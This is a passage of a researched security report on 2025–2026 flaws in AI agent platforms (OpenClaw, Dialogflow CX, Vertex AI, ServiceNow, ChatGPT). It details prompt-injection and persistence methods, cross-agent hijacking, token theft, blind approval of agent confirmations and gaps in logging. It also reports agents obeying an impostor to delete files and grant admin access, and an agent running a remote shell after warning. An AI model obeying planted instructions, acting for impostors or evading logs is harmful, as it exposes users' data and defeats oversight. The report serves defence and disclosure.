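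A thief with the secret keys could use the owner's paid AI models and other accounts directly, even after the owner removed the skill. This is token theft, and criminals could also attempt it without a skill. Adversa AI relays a warning from the security company Hudson Rock that the makers of common information-stealing malware were already preparing to collect OpenClaw's files. OpenClaw kept these files in the same folder on every computer, so the malware could find them easily.

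### Instructions that return on a schedule

Some skills contained no hidden program. One that VirusTotal examined, called "wake-up", invited agents to join a "collective consciousness". It installed a file named HEARTBEAT.md and instructed the agent to work through it every four hours. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature triggered each run, in which the agent contacted an outside server, uploaded short pieces of text and collected new instructions. The skill also instructed the agent to recruit others, and its server counted the "infections".

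VirusTotal thought the skill was probably an art project or a social experiment. But whoever ran the server could have changed the instructions at any time, as Moltbook's operators could with their heartbeat file. The server might have asked for a line of poetry at first and for the traveller's appointments a few days later. Someone who checked the skill before installing it would have seen only the request to contact the server, because the later instructions did not exist yet.

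An attacker may not need the owner to install anything. Irregular points out that the agent can edit its own HEARTBEAT.md, so a hostile post that persuades it to copy one line into that file can turn a single prompt injection into a lasting instruction. The line then appears to come from the owner, and nothing shows that a stranger wrote it. Irregular adds that the checklist's short items leave little room for any warning that might make the agent hesitate. Irregular based this on an analysis of the design and did not report testing it on live agents.

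The installer for another skill, "devinism", which was presented as the first AI religion, added reminders to two files that the agent reads even more often: SOUL.md, which describes its personality, and AGENTS.md, which contains rules for its behaviour. OpenClaw loads both files every time it runs. The reminders might remain after the skill is deleted, and the same method could add a rule telling the agent never to ask before running a command.

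Antivirus software is poorly suited to finding such a change because no suspicious program has to keep running. The owner could find it by opening the files, which are plain text, but would have to know which lines belonged there. The scheduled activity would also be hard to notice because heartbeats run out of the owner's view.

### Separate computers, shared weaknesses

People who prefer to host their own agents can point out that the OpenClaw project has no central store of its users' tokens, so an attacker has to reach each computer separately. A flaw in one owner's settings does not expose anyone else. The Moltbook breach supports this argument because it did not expose the owners' email and airline credentials.

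The argument is weaker for flaws in the program itself. Every vulnerable gateway had the same flaws and, unless its owner had changed it, the same local address. One malicious page could therefore have worked on any visitor who ran the program, even if the attacker didn't know who they were. The attacker would still have had to bring people to the page, but a popular website or a shared link could have brought many.

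ClawHub is also a central point, where criminals could publish a skill once and wait for people to install it on their own machines, as some did. The program's official releases are another, because owners have to trust whoever publishes them. Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog that he used to publish every release alone and that a second employee of the project's foundation now shares the work.

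Steinberger wrote in OpenClaw's defence that it is meant for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also shares its tools. In the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objected that they had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access to the computer. That is a fair reason not to treat the paper's results as typical, but it does not apply to the dashboard attack, which could begin with the guardrails on and switch them off.

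He also wrote that most of the project's security work targets threats that arise when several people share an agent, which most users never face. But both gateway attacks worked against one person using OpenClaw on a laptop. They exploited the gateway's ordinary behaviour, such as allowing unlimited local password guesses and automatically approving local devices.

Self-hosting also slows fixes, because each owner has to install them. OpenClaw's developers can publish a fix within a day, but Oasis Security warned that many employers do not know which of their developers' machines run the program. Self-hosting protects owners from the theft of a central token store, but they take on much of the security work. The *OpenClaw Security Report* by the audit firm CertiK compares running such an agent to "managing a privileged employee".

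### Repairs and the state of the project

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports, by Steinberger's count. The developers published 535 as advisories, almost five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw, they published 14 and rejected 95. Many of the rejected reports described things the program is meant to do, such as running commands. The totals therefore depend as much on how many people were looking for flaws as on how unsafe the program was, but 14 critical advisories in under four months is still a lot for software that holds people's keys.

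The developers wrote down what counts as a security flaw, tightened the lists of permitted actions and moved some features from the core program into optional plugins. They also changed how OpenClaw handles credentials, so that prompts and logs can contain a reference to a key instead of the key itself. On ClawHub, they closed more than 700 moderation cases in about a month. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills an automatic scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious, which suggests how hard it is to sort skills automatically.

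Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and runs a team there called Claw Labs, while a foundation looks after OpenClaw. OpenAI also supports the project and arranged an outside audit through its *Patch the Planet*, a programme in which security engineers help open-source maintainers find and fix flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). It rated none critical, two high, 16 medium and six low.

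Several flaws involved permissions that did not follow a request through all its steps. In others, OpenClaw checked one action and then performed a different one. The auditors also stressed that a long-running task must lose its access as soon as the owner withdraws it. For example, if the traveller removed a colleague's permission to use her agent, any task the colleague had already started should stop. The developers fixed all the flaws that needed action, and released the fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The latter is a long-term release for people who update less often.

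ClawBeat reported the audit on 21 September. Five days later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, in the link between OpenClaw and Slack. The flaw was missing authorization, which means that software carries out a request without properly checking that the sender is allowed to make it.

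## Google Dialogflow CX: one editable agent that could control the rest

Google's Dialogflow CX is a cloud service for making chatbots and voice assistants, which companies use for customer support, banking and health care. Until Google fixed it in 2026, a flaw in the service could let someone with permission to edit one agent take control of a company's other agents, according to *Rogue Agent* (2026), a report by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw. Companies that build agents on Dialogflow CX depend on Google to inspect the service and install fixes, whereas people who run OpenClaw can do both on their own computers.

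### Playbooks and Code Blocks

Suppose the traveller's airline uses Dialogflow CX for the chat window on its website, and she types that she wants to move her flight. The airline's agent answers her, working from a playbook, which Google Cloud's *Playbooks* describes as the basic building block of such an agent. A playbook states a goal in ordinary language, lists the steps for reaching it and can include sample conversations. Each time she writes, Dialogflow sends the playbook's text and the conversation so far to one of Google's Gemini models.

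Written instructions leave some decisions to the model. Developers who want something to happen the same way every time can add a Code Block, a short Python program that runs at set points in the conversation. Google Cloud's *Code blocks* includes examples that greet the customer, choose the agent's next action and make it reply with exact words.

An airline might have one agent for bookings, another for lost luggage and a third for its own staff, all in the same Google Cloud project. A project is a container for a company's cloud resources, with its own permissions. An administrator can limit a developer's access to a single agent. Google Cloud's *Access control* gives the example of an account that can reach one specified agent "but not other agents in the project". A developer with access only to the luggage agent should therefore be unable to change the booking agent.

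### How one agent's code reached the others

Code Blocks ran on Google's machines, in an environment that customers could not see into or control. Varonis found that, within a project, all agents that used Code Blocks shared this environment, even though Google's permissions separated them in the console, the website where developers edit them.

One file in that environment prepared every Code Block. It put some of Google's code before the developer's and ran the two together, which gave the Code Block access to the conversation and the function that sends replies. Varonis found that a Code Block could overwrite this file. Google had not limited what the Python code could do, and the code ran with enough rights to change system files.

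An attacker who could edit the luggage agent would add a Code Block that downloaded an altered copy of the file and replaced the original with it. From then on, the altered file would handle the Code Blocks of every agent in the project, including the booking agent. Whenever a customer wrote to one of these agents, the file could send the conversation to the attacker's server. It could also make the agent ask the customer to log in again. If the customer typed a password, it would reach the attacker with the next copy of the conversation.

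All of this required only the dialogflow.playbooks.update permission on one agent. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that because a playbook can contain a Code Block, anyone with this permission could run their own code in the shared environment. The permission's name suggests only a right to edit text.

The attacker's code could read the conversation and send a reply whatever the model did. A model may recognise and ignore a prompt injection, but this attack did not depend on the model's response, so better training against prompt injection would not have helped.

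### What an intruder could have done with the agents

Varonis demonstrated the attack on its own agents by copying conversations and inserting false login requests. It did not report abusing the other abilities of Code Blocks, which Google Cloud's *Code block system library* lists. An intruder could probably have used all of them, because the altered file ran with the same access as the genuine code.

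| What a Code Block can use | What it is for | What an intruder could do with it | Did Varonis demonstrate this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation history | Checking what the customer has asked for | Read the customer's messages, the agent's replies and the results of any tools it has used | Yes, for the messages and replies |
| Session variables | Looking up details that the airline's website has passed to the agent | Copy those details, which may include a key to the customer's account | It found that they were readable, and gave the session's ID as an example |
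| Set replies | Giving the customer exact wording | Send any text in the agent's name, such as a request for a password | Yes |
| The agent's tools | Looking up or changing something in another system | Read or change bookings | No |

The tools matter most for calendars and bookings. A Code Block can call a tool without passing the result to the model, so the call need not appear in the chat. *Building a Healthcare Assistant with Vertex AI Playbooks*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, gives an agent a tool for checking when doctors are available. An intruder who controlled such an agent could have read the doctors' availability and, if the tool also took bookings, might have been able to cancel patients' appointments.

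How much further the intruder could get would depend on how the tool proves its identity to the other system. Google Cloud's *Playbook tools* describes several methods. With one, the airline stores a single key to its reservation system in Google's Secret Manager, and Dialogflow attaches the key when the agent calls the tool. An intruder could use the tool while the attack lasted but would probably never see the key. If the reservation system accepts that key for any customer, this agent hijacking might still let the intruder change the bookings of people who had never used the chat.

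The airline's website can also pass the customer's access token to the agent as a session variable. Code Blocks can read session variables, so an intruder could have stolen the token. Repairing the agent would not have ended the access that the stolen token gave.

### Why the airline might not have noticed

After replacing the file, the attacker could restore the luggage agent's original Code Block. An administrator who opened the console would then see the approved code, but the altered file would keep running in an environment the administrator could not inspect. Google's logging service did not record the change to the file or the attacker's added code.

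The attacker had to edit a playbook, which could leave a trace. The Hacker News advised companies to search their logs of changes to Dialogflow data for edits by unusual users or at unusual times. However, these are Data Access logs, which Google leaves off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis product, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. A company that had never turned them on would probably have no record of the edit. Error messages from failed requests might also reveal a malicious Code Block if its code caused an error.

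The traveller would have had even fewer signs that something was wrong, because the request for her password would have appeared in the chat window on the airline's real website. The usual advice to check the address would not have protected her.

It is less clear how long an attack could have lasted. Varonis writes that the malicious code persisted but does not say for how long. Code Blocks ran on Cloud Run, a Google service that starts and stops copies of a program as demand changes, and a new copy might have started with the genuine file. An attacker who still had permission to edit the agent could then have repeated the attack by editing it again.

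### An open route to the internet

Varonis also found that Code Blocks could connect freely to the internet. The attack used this access to download the altered file and to send conversations out. Google's documentation says Code Blocks "cannot make remote calls directly" and gives a popular Python library as an example of what developers cannot use. Varonis used a different library, which comes with Python. A developer who trusted the documentation would have had no reason to worry about data leaving this way.

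The open connection also let an intruder bypass VPC Service Controls, which set a boundary around a company's cloud services to stop data from leaving. Code Blocks ran in an environment outside that boundary, so an intruder could send conversations out even if the company had placed its agent inside. The intruder could also send commands back in over the same connection.

A smaller weakness was that Code Blocks could reach the metadata service, an internal address where software on Google's cloud can collect credentials, and obtain an access token for a Google-managed account. The token was of little use because the account had few rights, but Varonis argued that an environment for running customers' code should never be able to request one.

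Dialogflow's separation between agents had failed before. NVD's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* records a flaw that let a developer who could edit one agent's links to outside services gain rights over resources in the whole project. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* describes how a person with access to an agent could similarly take over the more powerful account that Dialogflow itself uses. Both attacks used credentials, whereas Rogue Agent used a shared file, so fixing one kind of fault would not have fixed the other.

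### The limits of the attack and the repair

An attacker would have needed permission to edit a playbook with Code Blocks, so the most likely attackers were a dishonest employee or someone who had broken into a developer's account. A company that let an outside contractor edit one unimportant agent would have given that contractor a possible way into the others.

The attack could reach only agents that used Code Blocks and were in the same project as the agent the attacker could edit. One airline's contractor could not have used it to reach another airline's agents, and a company that kept each agent in a separate project would not have exposed them to one another. The damage could still have been serious for one company and its customers.

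Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June, and Varonis published its findings on 7 July. Google's repair protected every customer at once, but it took about seven months, during which customers could not repair the environment themselves. They could have reduced the risk by restricting who could edit playbooks if they had known about the flaw.

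Neither company knows of any criminal use. A Google spokesperson said the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to do anything, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Google's statement is stronger evidence than the lack of customer reports, because Google could see into the environment and customers could not. But Google did not say in the statement which records it had checked, and its own logging service had not recorded the change in Varonis' test.

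Varonis writes that both companies recommend reviewing past playbook edits. Customers have nothing to install, but they may still want to know whether someone used the flaw before June. Some may never have heard of it. The Hacker News reported that the flaw received no CVE number, so a security team that relies on the public catalogue would not find it there.

### Vertex AI: a token for a whole project's files

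The metadata service gave out a much more useful token on another Google service, Vertex AI Agent Engine, which runs agents that developers have written themselves. Agent Engine has since become part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. In *Double Agents*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe building an agent with a tool that requested and displayed the token.

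The token belonged to a service agent, which is an account that Google creates so that one of its services can use a customer's resources, not an AI agent. By default, this account could read every file in the project's Cloud Storage, Google's file-storage service. Unit 42 stole the token from the AI agent and used it to read the files directly. The access didn't depend on the AI agent's task, so an agent that only answered questions about opening hours would have had the same access as one that prepared invoices.

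The token also gave access to some of Google's own resources. Unit 42 downloaded restricted software packages that Google uses to run the service, and found internal files that named further storage areas. It tried to open one of those storage areas and failed. It also asked whether an intruder could alter the packages, which might have affected other customers' agents. Google confirmed that its controls prevent the service agent from altering them.

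An attacker would have had to get a malicious agent running in the victim's project. A developer with the right permission could do that, but so could an outsider who published a useful-looking agent and waited for a company to install it, as criminals did with skills on ClawHub. *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), a 31 March entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, has a title that could suggest a real attack, but Unit 42 describes only its own test.

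Unit 42 came closer than Varonis to reaching people's calendars. The token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and the customer could not narrow them. But to open a calendar, the account behind the token also needed permission to use the company's Google Workspace data, which it did not have by default. Unit 42 considers this an effective barrier. If a company had granted that permission so that its agent could arrange meetings, a thief with the token might have been able to read those calendars too.

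Google responded by explaining the accounts more fully in its documentation and recommending that customers replace the default account with one that has only the permissions their agent needs. It also changed the way developers deploy agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work.

Google now also offers a stronger protection. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a separate identity for each agent, with tokens that normally work only in the environment where the agent runs. A thief who tried to use a copied token on another computer would get an error. Malicious code inside the agent could still use the token, so the agent's permissions would still matter. Customers have to choose this option. Otherwise, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents use the default service agent, which agents in the same project share.

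### IBM's tests of two agent products

The problem also exists outside Google. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a product with its owner's permission. The paper does not name either product.

One platform let users build chatbot agents from ready-made tools or their own Python tools, and publish them. The researchers asked an agent to write and run a program that would give them a remote command line on the machine behind the platform. The model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then ran it. The researchers could also have run the program without the model, because a page for testing new tools ran any code a user supplied.

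The platform's designers had imposed few restrictions because they saw it as a place to experiment and expected users to add protections before putting an agent to serious use. But users could not add protections to the underlying machine. The researchers found internal addresses and security certificates from the command line that might have helped an intruder go further. The machine could also connect freely to the internet, as in Dialogflow.

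They also found that files remained in the environment after a session ended, so one user might have been able to read files left by another user's agent. This fault might therefore have crossed from one customer to another, which Rogue Agent never did. Eykholt and colleagues did not report taking over anyone else's agent, and the harm would depend on what the agents had saved. Files left by agents that worked with calendars might have included people's appointments. A saved access token would have been worse, because the next user could have opened the calendar itself.

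The second product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and suggested repairs. A stranger with no special permission could attack it. The researchers hid instructions in a bug report so that the assistant would see them but people reading the page would not. When the project's owner asked the assistant to look at the report, it followed the hidden instructions and gave the researchers control of the container it ran in. From there they could reach stored copies of other projects that used the assistant. The researchers tested a separate copy of the service, but a travel assistant built the same way could have exposed other customers' itineraries.

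The assistant's developers had counted the owner's request as approval, and told the researchers that the owner was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That is hard to defend when the owner cannot see the instructions. The developers had also relied on their company's existing cloud monitoring, which did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. A record of the agent's steps could have helped them work out what had happened, but the products did not always keep one.

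## ServiceNow: taking over workplace agents with an email address

An attacker could have taken control of a company's agents on ServiceNow without an account there, whereas in Dialogflow CX an attacker needed permission to edit one agent before reaching the others through their shared environment. Companies use ServiceNow's cloud software to run internal services such as IT support. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) states that 85% of Fortune 500 companies use it.

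In October 2025 Aaron Costello, chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, reported that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee and give orders to the employer's AI agents. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher. It is listed as CVE-2025-12420, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

### How a request gets from Slack to ServiceNow

Suppose the traveller needs a new laptop before her trip. Her employer has connected Slack to Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot, so she can request one in Slack without logging in to ServiceNow. Virtual Agent matches her request to a topic, a fixed sequence of steps that a developer has written for one task, and can only carry out those steps.

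According to ServiceNow's *Exploring Virtual Agent API*, the chat tool sends a user's message to ServiceNow, which checks the request and passes it to Virtual Agent or a human support worker. ServiceNow then sends the reply to the chat tool, which displays it.

ServiceNow has to identify both the program sending the message and the employee using that program. The program can identify itself with a fixed secret, which works like a password. To identify the employee, ServiceNow can use auto-linking, which compares the email address on her chat account with those in its user list. If it finds a match, ServiceNow treats her as authenticated without requiring her to log in, according to its *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*. Virtual Agent then acts with her permissions.

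Many people know an employee's email address, so auto-linking is safe only if a trustworthy system supplies the address. Normally that system is her employer's chat service, which has already logged her in. The sample script in ServiceNow's documentation takes the address from another system's response, not from anything she types.

Both methods are older than ServiceNow's AI agents. ServiceNow lists them as features of the Virtual Agent API, the interface for outside chat tools, from version 1.0.9 onwards.

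### How the route came to reach the agents

ServiceNow's AI agents, which are part of an application called Now Assist AI Agents, plan their own steps instead of following a topic's script. To let other companies' agents work with its own, ServiceNow added new connections to the Virtual Agent API in version 5.0.24 of the application. These connections also relied on a fixed secret and auto-linking.

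AppOmni found that ServiceNow had given the connections the same secret on every customer's system. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any company where the connections were active. ServiceNow also linked the sender to whichever employee's email address they put in the request, without requiring further proof.

Each customer has its own copy of the platform, so breaking into one did not give an attacker access to the others. But the attacker could repeat the attack on other customers with the same secret and a different email address.

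The route intended for outside agents required a ServiceNow account. Costello studied its code and found that it rewrote each request and placed it in Virtual Agent's queue, where a hidden topic started the chosen agent. An attacker could send a request in the same form through the chat route, which required only the shared secret and an email address.

Customers could not inspect the hidden topic in ServiceNow's design tool. An agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user had the necessary permissions. It did not have to be deployed to the channel where it ran, although, according to AppOmni, people generally believed it did. A company could therefore be at risk from an agent it had never put to use.

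### Why the login protections did not help

Many companies protect logins with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Many also use single sign-on, in which employees log in to all their work software through one company system. Neither prevented this attack, because the attacker did not have to log in as the employee. ServiceNow accepted the secret as proof that a request came from a trusted program and relied on that program to identify the employee.

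Costello argues that multi-factor authentication would have stopped the attack if ServiceNow had required it when linking accounts. Customers can add this requirement themselves, but changing the setting has no effect unless the linking script also carries out the check.

Costello doubts that single sign-on would help if the attacker creates an account and later tries to log in to it, because the attacker could have instructed an agent to enable direct login or to create a way into the data that required no login.

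### From a chat message to an administrator's account

Costello demonstrated the attack by impersonating an administrator. He used the Record Management agent, which ServiceNow supplied with the application as an example and which could create records in any table of the database. The agent's identification number was the same on every customer's system, as was the administrator role's, so he did not have to look up either number on the victim's system.

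He instructed the agent to create a user account and then give it the administrator role. ServiceNow sent the agent's replies to a preset address he could not access, so he could not see the new account's identification number. He put both instructions in one message so that the agent could use the number from the account it had just created.

ServiceNow had set the agent's tool to require supervision, so the agent stopped and asked for confirmation. Costello could not see the question but knew it was coming, so he waited a few seconds and sent his approval. He did the same for the administrator role, then used the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page to set a password and logged in as an administrator.

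The confirmation step failed because the agent put its question to the same false administrator who had made the request.

Costello hijacked the agent by impersonating its user, whereas a thief with a stolen Moltbook key could impersonate only the agent.

### What the old fault did and what the agent added

| | With the older chatbot alone | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker could request | Tasks that developers had built as topics, or a transfer to support staff | Anything that both the agent's tools and the impersonated employee's permissions allowed |
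| Effect of not seeing replies | The attacker could not hold a conversation | The agent could finish the work after approvals sent blindly |
| What AppOmni demonstrated | A message to support staff in an administrator's name | A new administrator account |

The authentication fault let the attacker gain access under a false identity. AppOmni considers the risk from this fault alone "relatively minimal". An attacker might have posed as an administrator and asked support staff to create an account for a contractor, but could not have answered any questions from the staff. The risk may have been higher at a company whose topics performed sensitive tasks without further checks.

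Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that by default the agent has the permissions of whoever invokes it. It added none of its own, and the real administrator could have created the same account by hand. The agent let someone who could not log in as the administrator use the administrator's permissions, and it handled the details that an outsider could not see.

An attacker who impersonated the traveller would have been limited to her permissions, so an administrator was a much more valuable target. With an administrator account, the attacker could have read whatever the company kept in ServiceNow, which might include medical and financial records. The attack would not have given access to the traveller's Slack account, because ServiceNow trusted the chat tool without receiving her Slack login. If her employer had also connected ServiceNow to staff calendars or a travel system, an attacker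 with administrator access might have been able to use those connections, though Costello did not test this.

### The dispute over calling it an AI vulnerability

AppOmni called BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". The company sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the AI's role. In *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, Willing (2026) points out that the attack needed no clever prompt injection and blames traditional faults such as the shared secret. Snyk (2026), another security company, argues that businesses must get the fundamentals right before they can secure agents.

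In the official record published by MITRE (2026), ServiceNow describes the flaw as one user impersonating another and doing what that person may do. It does not call the flaw an AI vulnerability either. However, the record classifies the weakness as "execution with unnecessary privileges", meaning software runs with more rights than it needs. This fits the powerful example agent better than the shared secret.

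The two sides disagree less than the label suggests, because Costello himself writes that agents amplify traditional flaws. The cause was poor authentication. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have protected a model from someone who appeared to be an administrator, so a company that tested only its models would have missed the flaw.

AppOmni had earlier found that a user with few permissions could hide instructions in a record that a more privileged colleague's agent later read, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intentional and clarified its documentation.

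### What an administrator would have seen

Virtual Agent keeps a record of each conversation, with the requester's name, a transcript and a list of the topics that ran, according to ServiceNow's *Virtual Agent interaction records*. After an attack, the record would have named the real administrator as the requester. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether someone "spoofed" the user who started the conversation.

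A colleague watching would have seen the administrator apparently ask for a new account and the agent ask for confirmation. Creating accounts is a normal part of an administrator's work. The real administrator would probably have seen nothing in Slack, because the attacker could send requests directly to ServiceNow.

The agent's activity logs might also have misled an investigator. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*, agents run their tools as the logged-in user, and logs help administrators find out who approved an action. Here the logs would presumably have pointed to the impersonated administrator, who would have had to persuade colleagues that someone else had made the request. The name displayed may vary, since people in a February 2026 thread on ServiceNow's forum, *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it*, described some changes appearing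 under "AI" instead of the employee's name.

Google Cloud has an alert for when an AI agent grants someone a sensitive role, and Google Cloud's *Persistence* includes a sample record in which the agent appears under its own identity. A record like that would have shown that an agent created the new administrator, but not that the person instructing the agent was an impostor.

Costello suggested two signs of the attack. The internet address recorded in ServiceNow's separate transaction logs would differ from the administrator's usual one, and the new account would have an email address from outside the company. The second sign would appear only if the attacker created an account, which Costello says the attack did not require.

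ServiceNow's newer monitoring tools might not have helped much. As of September 2026, ServiceNow's *Agent traceability and monitoring* describes logs of offensive content, attempted prompt injection and sensitive topics. A plain request to create an account might not have appeared in any of these logs.

### The repair and the affected versions

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October. It replaced the shared secret and removed the Record Management agent. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install the updates themselves. AppOmni lists these versions:

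| Application | Affected versions | Earliest fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.1 and earlier, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The official record lists Now Assist AI Agents as affected from version 5.0.26. A customer with one of the two earlier versions should follow AppOmni's wider range.

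ServiceNow emailed its customers in October but kept its advisory on a customers-only portal. The public CVE entry did not appear until 12 January 2026. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave customers who host their own systems time to update.

ServiceNow customers received the example agent only when they installed the AI application, according to Costello's report. He made a broader claim to TechInformed, that all customers were at risk because ServiceNow gave everyone the agent. AppOmni found the two affected applications in use at nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers.

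ServiceNow said it knew of no criminal use of the flaw, and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation as of 14 January. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a false conversation looked genuine in the main log and ServiceNow did not explain how it had checked. *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that attackers had apparently exploited a different ServiceNow flaw to access customer data.

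Costello warns that the repair stopped this attack but left in place the design choices that allowed it. Customers can still build powerful agents and link accounts without a second check. In March 2026, ServiceNow's documentation still described automatic linking by email address for Slack and Teams. That can be safe if the chat service has verified the employee and nobody else can send requests in that service's name.

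### The same mistake in other software

Agents can also misidentify people within a single chat tool. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher changed their display name on Discord, a chat service, to match an agent owner's name. When the researcher contacted the agent in a different channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and give someone else administrator access. The paper recommends that agents also check the owner's user ID, which Discord does not let people change.

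Sentry, a service that developers use to track software errors, had a flaw in how its single sign-on linked accounts (CVE-2025-22146). An attacker who could get a login provider to vouch for a victim's email address could confirm the link and then log in as the victim. *AuraForge* (2026) describes a test in which AI coding agents had to write this part of Sentry's software. All four solutions checked that the user was logged in, but not that the user owned the account being linked. They passed the software's human-written tests, and only an additional set of generated tests exposed the mistake.

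## ChatGPT: hidden tasks run through a victim's connected apps

The security company Check Point published details of an attack on ChatGPT on 8 September 2026, according to OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026). While ChatGPT answered an ordinary question, it also read the victim's Gmail and passed the contents to a different ChatGPT account. On ServiceNow, the attacker had to pose as an employee, but this attack needed no false identity because it ran in the victim's own session.

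Other researchers also found faults in ChatGPT that year, including one in its web page and one in its tool for creating agents.

### Separate containers, one package service

If the traveller asks ChatGPT to add up her expenses from a spreadsheet, it may write a short program and run it in a container, a closed-off environment on OpenAI's machines. Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that OpenAI designed the containers so that they could not connect directly to the internet or to another account's containers.

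Programs often need packages, which are ready-made code that developers publish online. OpenAI kept copies in an internal store so that containers could install them without going online. The store ran on Artifactory, software made by JFrog, and containers belonging to different accounts shared it.

Artifactory also lets software attach labels to the files it stores. The containers only needed to download packages, but their credentials also let them read and write these labels. A container in one account could therefore write text in a label, and a container in another account could read it moments later. Check Point split longer texts across several labels and reassembled them in the other container. It called the result a "shared clipboard", according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

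The shared file in Google's Dialogflow CX exposed only agents in the same customer's project, but the labels in OpenAI's store connected the accounts of unrelated users. An attacker therefore needed only a ChatGPT account of their own. Anyone else who knew where to look could probably have read the stolen mail too, unless the attacker had encrypted it.

Cutting the containers off from the internet was a sensible precaution, meant to remove the ability to send data out, which is one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. But the labels gave ChatGPT a way to do this without using the internet.

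### One message, two tasks

The labels only let containers exchange text, so the attacker still needed a prompt injection to get the victim's ChatGPT to read them. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant the instruction. The victim could paste in a prompt from someone else, open a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that another person has set up with their own instructions.

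An instruction in a pasted prompt or a custom GPT shows fewer signs of being untrustworthy than one in a stranger's calendar event. A pasted prompt looks like the user's own words, and a custom GPT's instructions come from the person who is supposed to write them. Training a model to prioritize its owner's words over outside text would probably not help much in either case.

In Check Point's test, the planted instruction was for ChatGPT to check the package store for further orders. The attacker wrote an order there from a separate account. The victim, who had connected Gmail, then asked an ordinary, unrelated question. In the same turn, ChatGPT fetched the order, searched the mailbox, left the emails in the store for the attacker's container to collect, and answered the victim's question.

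The attacker could presumably have changed the order at any time because it was stored outside the conversation, perhaps requesting recent invoices one day and the traveller's hotel bookings the next. Someone who read the pasted prompt carefully would have found an instruction to look something up, but perhaps no mention of email.

In this case of agent hijacking, the attacker used ChatGPT's access to Gmail without obtaining the victim's password or access token. The attacker's access therefore depended on the victim continuing to use the affected conversation or custom GPT. A popular custom GPT could have exposed many people, because everyone who used it would have loaded the same instruction. This larger attack is an inference from how custom GPTs work, since Check Point demonstrated the attack on only one victim.

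### What the victim could have noticed

The answer looked normal and contained nothing from the hidden search. The only sign that Divya mentions is a short label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. A victim who had asked about something unrelated, such as the weather in London, might have wondered why ChatGPT needed Gmail, but one who had asked about a flight confirmation would have expected the label.

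eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting. It would probably have exposed the hidden search in the weather example, because a request to open Gmail would have appeared for no obvious reason. In the flight example, the traveller might have approved the search without noticing that it was not the one she wanted. The setting would also have done nothing for files she had uploaded or things she had already typed, because ChatGPT did not need a connected app to read those.

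An employer would have had trouble detecting the theft. The stolen mail travelled between two containers through a service inside OpenAI, and the attacker did not need a server to receive it. A company monitoring its own network would presumably have seen only an employee's normal use of ChatGPT.

### The limits of the attack and the repair

The attacker could reach only what the victim's session could reach. That meant the conversation and any uploaded files, plus any connected apps, which could include Gmail, Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub. The victim also had to open or paste something the attacker had prepared and then send a message, so an attacker could not simply pick an account and read its mail.

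OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had retired the package service used in the research, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. Nobody had reported criminal use when the findings came out, according to Security Arsenal's *ChatGPT Prompt Injection Flaw Exfiltrated Gmail Data to Attacker Account* (2026). TechRadar's article describes only Check Point's demonstration, although its headline refers to strangers reading Gmail messages.

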